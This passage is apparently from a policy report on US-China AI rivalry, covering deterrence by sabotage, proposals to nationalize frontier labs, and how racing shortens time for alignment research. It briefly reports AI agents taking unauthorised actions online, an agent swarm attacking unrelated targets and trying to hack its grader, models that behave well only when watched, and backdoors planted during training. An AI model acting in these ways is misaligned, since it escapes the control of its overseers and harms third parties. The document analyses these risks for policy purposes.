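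The critics' two charges are hard to reconcile, because a threat of sabotage that no government would dare to carry out will not cause a war. They are easiest to reconcile for limited attacks, which a government might expect to get away with. Mueller thinks that great powers are fairly easy to deter from major war, because the harm it would do them is obvious, and that smaller or deniable actions are harder to prevent. A small attack could fail to stop the project and still start a conflict that neither side wanted.

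History partly supports both sides. The historian A.J.P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. None of those powers had nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars. The record since 1945 is the better guide to the United States and China. It suggests that open war over AI is unlikely, but it provides much less evidence about covert sabotage.

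### Whether the threatened state would stop

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also deny the third claim. They argue that a government loses its AI project whether it halts because of a threat or carries on and is attacked. They consider the two losses "essentially the same", so the threat gives a government little reason to stop. Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, also finds that the proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

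Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would help even if a state refused to stop. They could also have disputed the objection's comparison of losses. A state that stops short of recursion keeps most of its AI programme, while one that goes ahead could lose much of it to sabotage. The objection works well against a demand to end AI development altogether, but MAIM demands less than that. A state would lose even less by stopping if its rival stopped too, and Delaney thinks China might accept that if it feared superintelligence enough to attack.

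The threatened state might not see it that way. Giving in to a foreign threat looks weak, and hawks might prevail even if a settlement would serve the country better. Delaney suggests that an American government could save face by attributing a slowdown to its own safety concerns. He also describes how China could do damage without attacking any chips, by planting hidden instructions in an American model during training or just claiming to have done so. The United States might then no longer trust the model with sensitive work. Alignment researchers would presumably have to check the model for hidden instructions.

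All this leaves open whether MAIM would be desirable if it did work. To judge that, Delaney compares three futures. Threats might escalate to nuclear war, they might lead to a long joint slowdown, or China might make none and the United States might race ahead alone. The value of the slowdown depends on the chance of solving alignment with the extra time, and on how good a future shared with China would be. To see how this works, suppose that the threats lead either to war or to a slowdown, that war and failed alignment are both worth nothing, and that the shared and American-led futures are equally good. Let *w* be the chance of war, *a*₁ the chance of solving alignment with extra time and *a*₀ the chance without it. The threats are then worth making only if

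(1 − *w*)*a*₁ > *a*₀.

If extra time would raise the chance of success from 50% to 60%, it is worth it only if the chance of war stays below about 17%. If it would double the chance of success from 10% to 20%, a chance of war up to almost 50% would be tolerable. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless without a pause will therefore accept risks that look reckless to people who expect it to go fairly well. Much of the disagreement over MAIM may be about how hard alignment is.

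### An American proposal to rehearse an intervention

Most of this debate is about China attacking the United States. *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security in August 2026, also considers the reverse. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific programme and worked on national security in the Obama administration. He recommends that the United States hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, which he defines as AI with human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. He also wants the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first.

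The report divides the race into four phases:

1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
2. One of them is on the cusp of it.
3. One has it and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

On Fearon's logic, a government should be most tempted to attack in the second phase, when the shift in power is close but has not yet happened. But the report warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved. A government might then miss the start of the second phase, or think it had begun when it hadn't.

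Stokes does not believe that AGI would automatically bring dominance. A country would have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, at a cost that compared well with other ways of getting them, and this might sometimes fail. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley. This puts him close to the critics on the first of Delaney's claims, yet he still wants to plan for intervention, which suggests that governments don't need to be certain of a strategic monopoly before they start planning to prevent one.

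Press coverage was blunter than the report's summary. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, sarcastically described the plan as bombing China's data centres "to smithereens". The passages Wilkins quotes from the report are more cautious, saying that a country that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The article also includes a remark that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". This describes what is feasible and doesn't recommend it, but an exercise on when and how to intervene could hardly avoid considering strikes.

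The proposal is modest evidence for Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction that sabotage would come to seem less outlandish. It also shows how hard it will be to reassure China. American and Chinese leaders had discussed AI in Beijing three months earlier and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. CNAS recommends such talks in the same list as the exercise. But a Chinese official could reasonably take the exercise as the better guide to American intentions. Mueller remarks that foreign audiences tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions.

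### How threats could drive projects out of sight

A government that means to continue its AI project despite threats of sabotage has an obvious reason to bury it, conceal it or spread it over many sites, because a rival can only sabotage what it can find and reach. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* concludes from Debs and Monteiro's work that a state trying to change the balance of power will want to keep its investments secret or ambiguous. It gives the example of Iran, which says its nuclear programme is peaceful but would say so whether or not it was true.

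Wildeford and Delaney write that an American government that refused to give way could promise massive retaliation, harden its data centres and make it hard for China to judge how far the work had got or where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination.

Critics who want to avoid threats altogether also recommend some concealment. Mazarr would have both countries pledge not to attack each other's AI, but he would also hide and disperse parts of the American system in case the pledge fails. Yet he endorses a warning, from a summary he asked ChatGPT to write, that strategies based on threats risk encouraging secrecy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mueller acknowledges in his chapter that a country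 cannot both make itself as safe as possible from attack and reassure its rival by staying vulnerable. Spare capacity and backup sites are probably better than concealment, since they protect a project without hiding it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is meant to prevent an opaque, heavily fortified race. Threatening fortified sites before they are finished may work against a large underground data centre, but it is less likely to work against a project spread across ordinary commercial data centres, or a new training method that only a few people know about.

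Secrecy would then make attacks prompted by false alarms more likely. Sarah Kreps, in her volume with colleagues, argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of one another's capabilities, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. If she is right, even a successful forced slowdown could be dangerous, because it would prolong that period, and secrecy would make the uncertainty worse.

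Protection would affect alignment research most directly by taking labour away from it. In the simple model of the alignment window, if hardening and dispersal take a fifth of AI research labour, a 12-month window yields 96 units of alignment work instead of 120. The window would have to last 15 months to yield 120 units. Protection might slow capability research enough to provide the three extra months, but this isn't guaranteed.

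The damage to outside review is harder to measure. Outside testers need access to the model and its training records, and a project that hides from foreign spies will give that access to fewer people. It will also publish less, because a paper that describes how a model deceives its monitors helps other researchers fix the fault but also shows a rival how capable the model is and perhaps how to sabotage it. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment show that a lab may withhold evidence even without a military threat.

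Some secrecy would help safety, because tighter security makes it harder for a reckless government or a criminal group to steal a dangerous model. A government could also give security clearances to outside reviewers, as it does for contractors on weapons programmes. But it would choose the reviewers, and other researchers could not check their findings.

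## The case for government control of frontier AI

People who want the American government to control frontier AI often argue from security. Keeping foreign spies out of an AI project requires powers that companies don't have, such as counter-espionage abroad and the kind of vetting that weapons programmes use. They argue that only a state can protect the country's lead, and that a state with a secure lead could slow down and work on alignment. Others reach a similar conclusion on democratic grounds, arguing that private owners should not hold so much power.

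Both the security argument and the democratic argument can justify nationalization, which means transferring a company, or control over its central decisions, to the state. The security argument leads to a secretive project that tries to reach superintelligence first, while the most detailed democratic proposal is for open public laboratories that don't pursue superintelligence.

### Plans for a national project

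Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the security argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In one of them, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will take charge of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, whether or not that turns out well. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The labs might then deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The retrospective *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* calls this the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. That description is fair only if nationalisation includes state control of companies that remain privately owned.

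The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, soon took up the idea. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, and all 12 commissioners approved the report. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top priority level for government orders. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch.

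Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI supplied many of those details after a year of research and more than 100 interviews. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists they asked, including some in government, thought the government would be bad at running such a project day to day. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) therefore proposes a partnership in which the labs build the systems while the government supervises from above and closely monitors security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

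### Whether there is a lead to protect

A lead in AI is worth little if a rival can steal the models. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Lab insiders told Harris and Harris, whose investigation ended in early 2024, that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, so the Chinese government might know more about a lab's latest work than the US government does. Harris and Harris conclude that the United States has no lead to lose until its labs are secure.

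Aschenbrenner thinks that no private company could protect its model weights once Chinese intelligence made stealing them its first priority. A government could vet researchers strictly, monitor them constantly and guard the data centres. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that stopping theft by a determined state may be impossible without government help. Companies also have a commercial reason to neglect security. One former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company expected only a light penalty for poor security, whereas fixing it might make the company lose the race.

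This evidence is weaker than the reports' confident tone suggests, because much of it comes from anonymous insiders whose claims outsiders cannot check. American models have also kept their public lead, which suggests that China has not caught up through theft, although a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to hide it. Harris and Harris add that even after a theft, the country with more chips could get more out of the same model.

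Even if all their evidence is right, it may not justify a single project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, points out that the government could provide strong security to several labs or require it of them. One national project would have fewer systems to defend than several labs but would be a more tempting target.

### How a lead could pay for alignment research

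Besides the threat of theft, labs face competition at home. Aschenbrenner notes that Western labs may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety but would have to coordinate to do it. If one lab slows down alone, another American company will overtake it well before China catches up.

His proposal appears in *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in *Situational Awareness*. A country that is well ahead could delay for six months at a critical moment, or switch a large fraction of its computing power from capabilities to alignment. He thinks a two-year lead could be decisive, but he expects a country with a two-month lead to do neither, because fear of China would drive it to race at full speed.

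The argument goes through five steps:

1. The government secures the model weights, so that a rival has to catch up by its own work.
2. It merges the labs. If the top lab is two months ahead of the next American lab and six months ahead of China, the merger triples the time it can give up before anyone overtakes it.
3. It pools the labs' chips, which may extend the lead over China further.
4. It stops raising capability once the alignment window has opened.
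5. It moves the AI research labour that capability work no longer needs to alignment.

The third step is odd because it speeds AI up in order to slow it down later. Pooling chips brings the window closer without adding time overall, and lets the project use the saved months inside the window, where they are more valuable. This is worthwhile only if the pause happens.

The simple model used earlier shows what the pause could be worth. Its baseline was 120 units of alignment work. With labour still at 100 units a month, a pause of *L* months with an alignment share of *s* raises the total to

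120 + 100 × *L* × *s*.

The numbers are again illustrative.

| Pause | Alignment share during the pause | Work done in the pause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 120 |
| 2 months | 50% | 100 | 220 |
| 6 months | 10% | 60 | 180 |
| 6 months | 50% | 300 | 420 |
| 24 months | 50% | 1,200 | 1,320 |

A six-month pause with 50% of labour on alignment produces three and a half times the baseline amount of alignment work. But a two-month pause at 50% produces more than a six-month pause at 10%, so a short lead can be worth more than a long one if the people who hold it are more willing to use it for safety.

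*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) suggests how much time a government might add. Its plans require different amounts of political will. In one, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months for safety work. In another, the US government secures one to three years. At a 50% share, the company's lead would allow 100 to 450 units of work and the government's 600 to 1,800. The upper figures depend on a lead far longer than the current one. With a lead of about half a year, Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would use up the entire US lead.

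Pausing also uses up the lead that a country could bargain with. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would get non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for safety rules and a halt to the spread of superintelligence. If the United States had just used up its lead on a pause, it would be negotiating with an equal. A two-year lead might be enough for both a pause and a strong bargaining position, but a six-month lead probably isn't. If China had secretly copied the model and kept going, a six-month American pause would put China six months ahead.

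### Whether the government would spend the lead on safety

The security argument is weakest on whether a government would give up some of its lead to pause. Aschenbrenner says that a lead of only months could be militarily decisive, and a president who believes him has a strong reason to keep those months. Forethought argues that centralizing AI to beat China would make it harder for the government to justify a pause at the crucial time, even with a bigger lead.

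The Commission has said little to ease this worry. Its recommendation contains nothing about safety. When Axios asked whether humans might lose control of AGI, Kuiken answered that he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government, and that there were risks to confront along the way. He gave a reason for the US to reach AGI first, but no reason to think it would slow down just before getting there.

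Aschenbrenner admits that he isn't confident a government project would be competent. He recalls that after Einstein warned the president about atomic weapons in 1939, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and that an American committee later spent months ignoring a British finding that a bomb was inevitable. He still favors a government project because he thinks startups under commercial pressure would handle the decisions even worse. He thinks the government should step in early so that it has a couple of years to learn.

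Good design might make a government project safer. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether a national project is wise, proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with the legal authority to block new training runs. Staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. The project would have to make a positive case that each stage was safe before starting it. It would need a research agenda for using automated systems to improve safety and a standing option to give up on building AGI quickly. Harris and Harris would also reserve computing power and staff for research on controlling superintelligence. They argue that investors won't pay for this, although the lab researchers they spoke to typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at between 10% and 80%.

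A private lab could adopt most of these rules, but only a government could impose them on every American lab at once. That advantage lasts only as long as the government keeps to the rules, and it would be most tempted to waive them when the race with China seemed close.

### Whether rivals would let the project continue

The plan also assumes that China neither catches up nor stops the project. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that the project would use too much energy to hide. They expect China to speed up its own work and disrupt America's. They also want the United States to actively delay Chinese progress from the start, which would make China even less likely to tolerate the project. China might also merge its own labs, perhaps more efficiently than the United States, and the American lead could then stay the same or shrink.

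Harris and Harris answer that a private company close to superintelligence would alarm China just as much as a government project would. That may be true of the last few months before superintelligence. Years earlier, though, Beijing would learn much more about American intentions from a declared national programme to reach superintelligence first than from a company's product launches.

### The democratic argument

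Aschenbrenner also objects to leaving superintelligence with a few executives, an objection that doesn't depend on whether the United States can keep a lead or whether China would allow it. He argues that democratic governments control armies, and that nobody tries to check the state's nuclear power by letting many companies own nuclear arsenals. In his view, courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, whereas the labs' special governance structures failed their first test.

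The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for government control from the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October 2026, he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout. He replied in November, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. He calls control of AI a question of sovereignty. One of his examples is a draft bill from Anthropic under which, in his account, regulators could block a model's release if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. Ackerman treats this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair, since a threshold for blocking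 a release doesn't license smaller harms. But he is right that it is strange for a company to help set the limit on how much danger it may impose on everyone else.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) offers a more detailed and more conditional plan. OpenAI and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026. If investors eventually decide that the companies cannot make enough money, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over both and split each in two. The companies' research would move to national laboratories overseen by Congress, which already manages about $200 billion of research and development. Their data centres would run like electricity or water utilities. Executives and investors would get no golden parachutes, and researchers would earn civil-service pay, which some might not accept. Switzerland,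 Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs, but on a much smaller scale.

This plan could lengthen the alignment window without anyone deciding to give up a lead. The laboratories would cooperate instead of competing to train models, and would limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public. They would try to make AI useful and stop pursuing AGI, which Schneier and Sanders call fanciful. China would probably find such laboratories less threatening than a Manhattan Project. But if AGI is feasible, a country that stops pursuing it while a rival continues will lose its lead. Nothing in the plan ensures that any time gained would go to alignment research. Ackerman's version is more likely to alarm rivals, because they would probably notice a government seizing what it believes is a weapon of mass destruction.

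The democratic argument also depends on the state being a safer owner than the companies, which critics dispute. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control in the name of safety, security or sharing the wealth. Such calls came from both ends of American politics in June 2026, when President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to partial public ownership, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026).

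The more serious problem is that government control could concentrate power. Competing companies can expose one another's misconduct, and Forethought argues that merging them would remove that check and make it easier for a small group to seize permanent control. Harris and Harris, who favour a strong government role, warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. Ackerman's proposal to use the Defense Production Act makes this worse, because the Act gives its powers to the president. Schneier and Sanders avoid some of the danger by relying on Congress and on local or regional ownership of the data centres. This makes their plan more democratic than Ackerman's, but it depends on a market collapse that may never happen.

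## The case for keeping the labs private

Most opponents of a government takeover still want some limits on the frontier labs. Some would accept security rules, outside testing or even a veto over the largest training runs. They object to the state owning or merging the labs because they think it would provoke China, give a few people too much power, or have drawbacks that outweigh the benefits of extra control.

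### Whether a state project invites attack

Hendrycks and colleagues reject both a Manhattan Project for AI and the opposite policy of lifting all restrictions, which they consider neither credible nor coherent. They imagine the project as a compound in the American desert, filled with chips that the government has directed there under the Defense Production Act. Top researchers would staff it, and a large fraction of them would have to be Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily find the compound, and an attacker could hit it before it finished its work. China would have reason to attack if it expected the project either to succeed or to get out of control, so the plan works only if China's leaders choose not to attack.

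According to the paper, the outcome of such a project depends on whether it outpaces China, whether China sabotages it, whether the United States keeps control of an intelligence recursion, and whether the recursion produces superintelligence or a superweapon. In one example, everything goes well except that the project produces no superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, but China still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. The paper calls extreme escalation the typical outcome and omnicide, the killing of everyone, the worst foreseeable one.

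The chart has no probabilities. As an illustration, if the project had a 70% chance of getting past each of the four hurdles after passing the earlier ones, it would have only a 24% chance of winning its monopoly.

Most of this reasoning applies to private projects too. The paper acknowledges that large corporations are already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects", and its proposed red line is recursion, regardless of who owns the chips. Satellites can photograph a company's data centre as easily as a government's. The desert compound is also the paper's own addition, since the Commission left such details to the executive branch. A national project adds a declared aim, which would alarm Beijing years earlier.

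Keeping the labs private gives China less reason to attack them, but it might still make sabotage more tempting. The United States would probably retaliate less for a cyberattack on a company than for one on a national weapons laboratory.

Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that a race between states would make officials reckless. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Officials afraid of losing to a rival might accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control of AI, which is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. But private labs look no more cautious by this measure, because the lab researchers who gave Harris and Harris estimates of 10% to 80% were building the technology anyway.

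### One project or several

Forethought finds that replacing all the Western AI projects with a single one would have two fairly clear effects and two that could go either way.

| | Effect of a single project | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western labs | Less | Regulation could also reduce it, and teams inside one project might still race |
| Racing with China | Unclear | Pooled chips would speed the US up, bureaucracy would slow it down, and China would respond |
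| Theft of models | Unclear | Theft would be harder, but thieves would try harder and start earlier |
| Concentration of power | More | The amount depends on the project's design and on how concentrated power would be anyway |

The uncertainty about theft weakens the security argument, which is mainly about China. Forethought reasons that better protection would stop many weaker thieves, but that China is among the most capable and would try harder. A merger might therefore protect models better against criminals and small states than against China. A very large project could also be harder to defend than several small ones, because it would have more staff and buildings. China might also respond to a merger by trying to slow US progress, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

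The effect on power is clearer. Competing labs have to sell their best models to keep up with one another, so the rest of the world gets access to them. A single project could keep its best system to itself. It would also be closer to the government, because it would not have to share the president's attention with rival labs. And someone could more easily train the system to be secretly loyal to a particular person or faction, because fewer outside experts could expose the fraud. Good design could reduce these dangers, for example through a rule letting private companies adapt and sell the project's models, but a government could withdraw such a rule whenever it liked.

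A merger could also weaken the incentive to publish safety research and reduce the number of approaches tried. Forethought notes that competition gives labs a reason to publish this research, because it makes them look responsible. Suppose four labs each try a different approach to alignment, each with an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, compared with 20% if a merged project backs only one of them. But having several labs also raises the risk of disaster, unless they share what works before any of them builds something dangerous. If each lab has an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A well-run merged project could also fund all four approaches, but if it didn't, there would be no competitor whose results could show its leaders that they had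 chosen badly.

Forethought's best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. It is much more confident that nobody should feel sure a merger would be good. The guess depends partly on Forethought's view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, which it recognises is lower than many people's estimates. Suppose a merger cut that risk by a tenth and raised the risk of permanent dictatorship by three percentage points, and that the two outcomes were equally bad. Someone who put the AI risk at 10% should oppose the merger, because it would reduce that risk by only one point, but someone who put it at 50% should support the merger, because the reduction would be five points. Forethought doubts that a merger would reduce the AI risk significantly, because it expects the race with China to intensify.

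The number of projects may matter less than how they are run. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models almost as good as its best with private companies. Separate labs could instead have to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. Either arrangement would probably be safer than a careless version of the other. The government could also own labs without merging them. Schneier and Sanders would nationalize two companies and split each one, which avoids part of Forethought's objection.

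### Control without ownership

A government worried about security mostly wants specific kinds of control over AI, such as deciding who can access a model's weights, which foreign customers may use it and what it does for the armed forces. It can have that control while shareholders still own the company and managers run most of its commercial business. Soft nationalization is the gradual growth of such control through contracts, rules, security demands and equity stakes. The government might start by monitoring a lab's work, then vet its staff, and in an emergency decide how the lab uses its computing power. At each stage it would take only as much control as its current worries required, with full seizure as a last resort, so the line between regulation and nationalization would blur.

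Seizing the labs would also be difficult. Some frontier labs belong to the world's largest companies, which have built their long-term plans around AI, and separating a lab from its parent would damage both. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Taking over the company would now mean fighting public shareholders as well as its founders and early investors.

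The government has already tried some of the milder options. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let it test early versions of their models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary accord that six companies signed on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These agreements show that a government can get labs to cooperate without owning them, but they are poor evidence that it could make a lab act against its own interests.

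A government convinced that superintelligence was near might want much more control. Lawsuits and falling share prices would seem minor next to a technology that could decide the country's future. Even without a formal takeover, enough soft controls would effectively nationalize a lab. Those who expect soft nationalization reply that officials would probably need several years to become that alarmed, and would try lesser measures in the meantime. But the length of task that AI can complete doubles every few months, so AI could become far more capable in those years.

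Soft control also carries some of the dangers of ownership. A president who can direct a lab's chips can take them away from alignment research even if the government owns no shares in the lab. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected speech.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both the hard and the soft versions because, in his view, both assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He thinks competition shows which ideas work, because companies can try them and fail. A government that part-owned AI systems would have to choose which companies to support, which technical solutions to develop and which uses to favour. He would rather address AI's risks through rules that apply generally and share its wealth through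 broad taxes. R Street's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026) reports that the ownership stakes discussed that summer ranged from the 5% that OpenAI offered the government to the 50% that Senator Sanders wanted it to take.

Thierer may well be right that state ownership would slow innovation, but this could help alignment research by delaying dangerous systems, as long as a rival didn't build them first. His argument about markets also works better for ordinary products than for safety. Customers quickly notice a model that deletes their files, but can't easily detect one that behaves well only when its inputs suggest it is being monitored, so they won't reward the lab that fixes this fault.

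### Whether competition wears down safety promises

Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful, is the best-known example of competition weakening a safety promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company cannot commit to the recommendations on its own.

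The policy says that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But the policy also says this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic changed its promise because of the prospect of being overtaken.

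In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed not only competition but also Washington's turn towards economic competitiveness and the difficulty of telling when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this proved little about whether they were dangerous, and more powerful models were available by the time slower laboratory studies finished. Anthropic also accepted that labs need government help against the most capable spies, which supports a larger role for the state, though not state ownership.

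Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think the change matters less than it first appears. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and the old policy had an escape clause that applied if competitors did not match those safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would pause. They still regret the loss of the pause commitment, because a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have pushed others to act. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

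Anthropic's February policy dropped a commitment that bears directly on the alignment window. The company had promised that once its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The policy instead recommends that the industry make such a case, and moves the threshold to the point where AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026. If the two measures are comparable, the company was close to the new threshold by then, and may have dropped the commitment shortly before it was most needed.

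Competition can also spread safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first safety policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes one way this happens. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. He is not a neutral source, and he admits that the method works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field.

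Companies have sometimes slowed down, too. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI and then Anthropic had paused some training after AI agents took unauthorised action on the internet. On 30 November, less than two weeks after its stock-market debut, Anthropic said it was delaying its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no particular incident had forced it to.

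In the simple model used earlier, six more weeks would add about 14 units of alignment work to the baseline of 120. They would add about 70 if half of AI research labour went to alignment. But a delay at one company lengthens the window only if that company would otherwise have closed it.

Amodei does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough. He wants laws that would limit how fast AI can carry out AI research and block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Such laws could bind all American labs without merging them or taking them over. In February Anthropic complained that safety had made little progress in federal policy. By the autumn the White House was considering whether to make its accord with the companies binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

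## The case that rivalry matters mainly through speed

Many people who worry about AI expect rivalry to do harm mainly by making companies and governments hurry, so that dangerous systems arrive before anyone knows how to align them. This could cut short the time available for alignment research even if no one attacks a data centre or seizes a lab.

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier labs signed an open letter, according to Tim Fist and Khan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote, in a passage quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

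### How hurry shortens the window

In the simple model used throughout, a 12-month window yields 12 × 100 × 10%, or 120 units of alignment work. If a race cuts the window to 8 months, the yield falls to 80 units. If pacing instead extends it by 12 months to 24, the yield rises to 240 units, three times as much as in the race.

Both figures assume that labs keep 10% of AI research labour on alignment. A lab that is falling behind will be tempted to cut that share. If the share fell to 5% during the race, only 40 units would remain. *Against racing to AGI* cites press reports that OpenAI promised its "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured and didn't deliver it, though there is no proof that competition was the cause. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

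Much of the pressure to move quickly would exist even if China had no AI industry. American labs are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, and idle hardware is expensive. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that opening a typical 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value.

China matters more as a reason for the government not to intervene. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, insisted in June that the US had to stay ahead, according to *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). The moderator of a Brookings discussion of the rivalry observed that people often use the language of a race to justify hugely expanding energy production and limiting the regulation of AI companies. Fear of China makes it harder to pass a law that could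 stop American labs from racing one another.

### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Dario Amodei called for everyone to slow down, though his own company was arguably winning the race. He writes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying them to learn about alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

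Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, then tried to hack the system grading them. The attacks did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

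His plan has three parts, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
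3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within hours with a proposal to limit the speed at which AI builds AI, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented, and the US government called the idea a hoax. Support was therefore stronger among the companies that would have to slow down than in the government that would have to enforce the limit.

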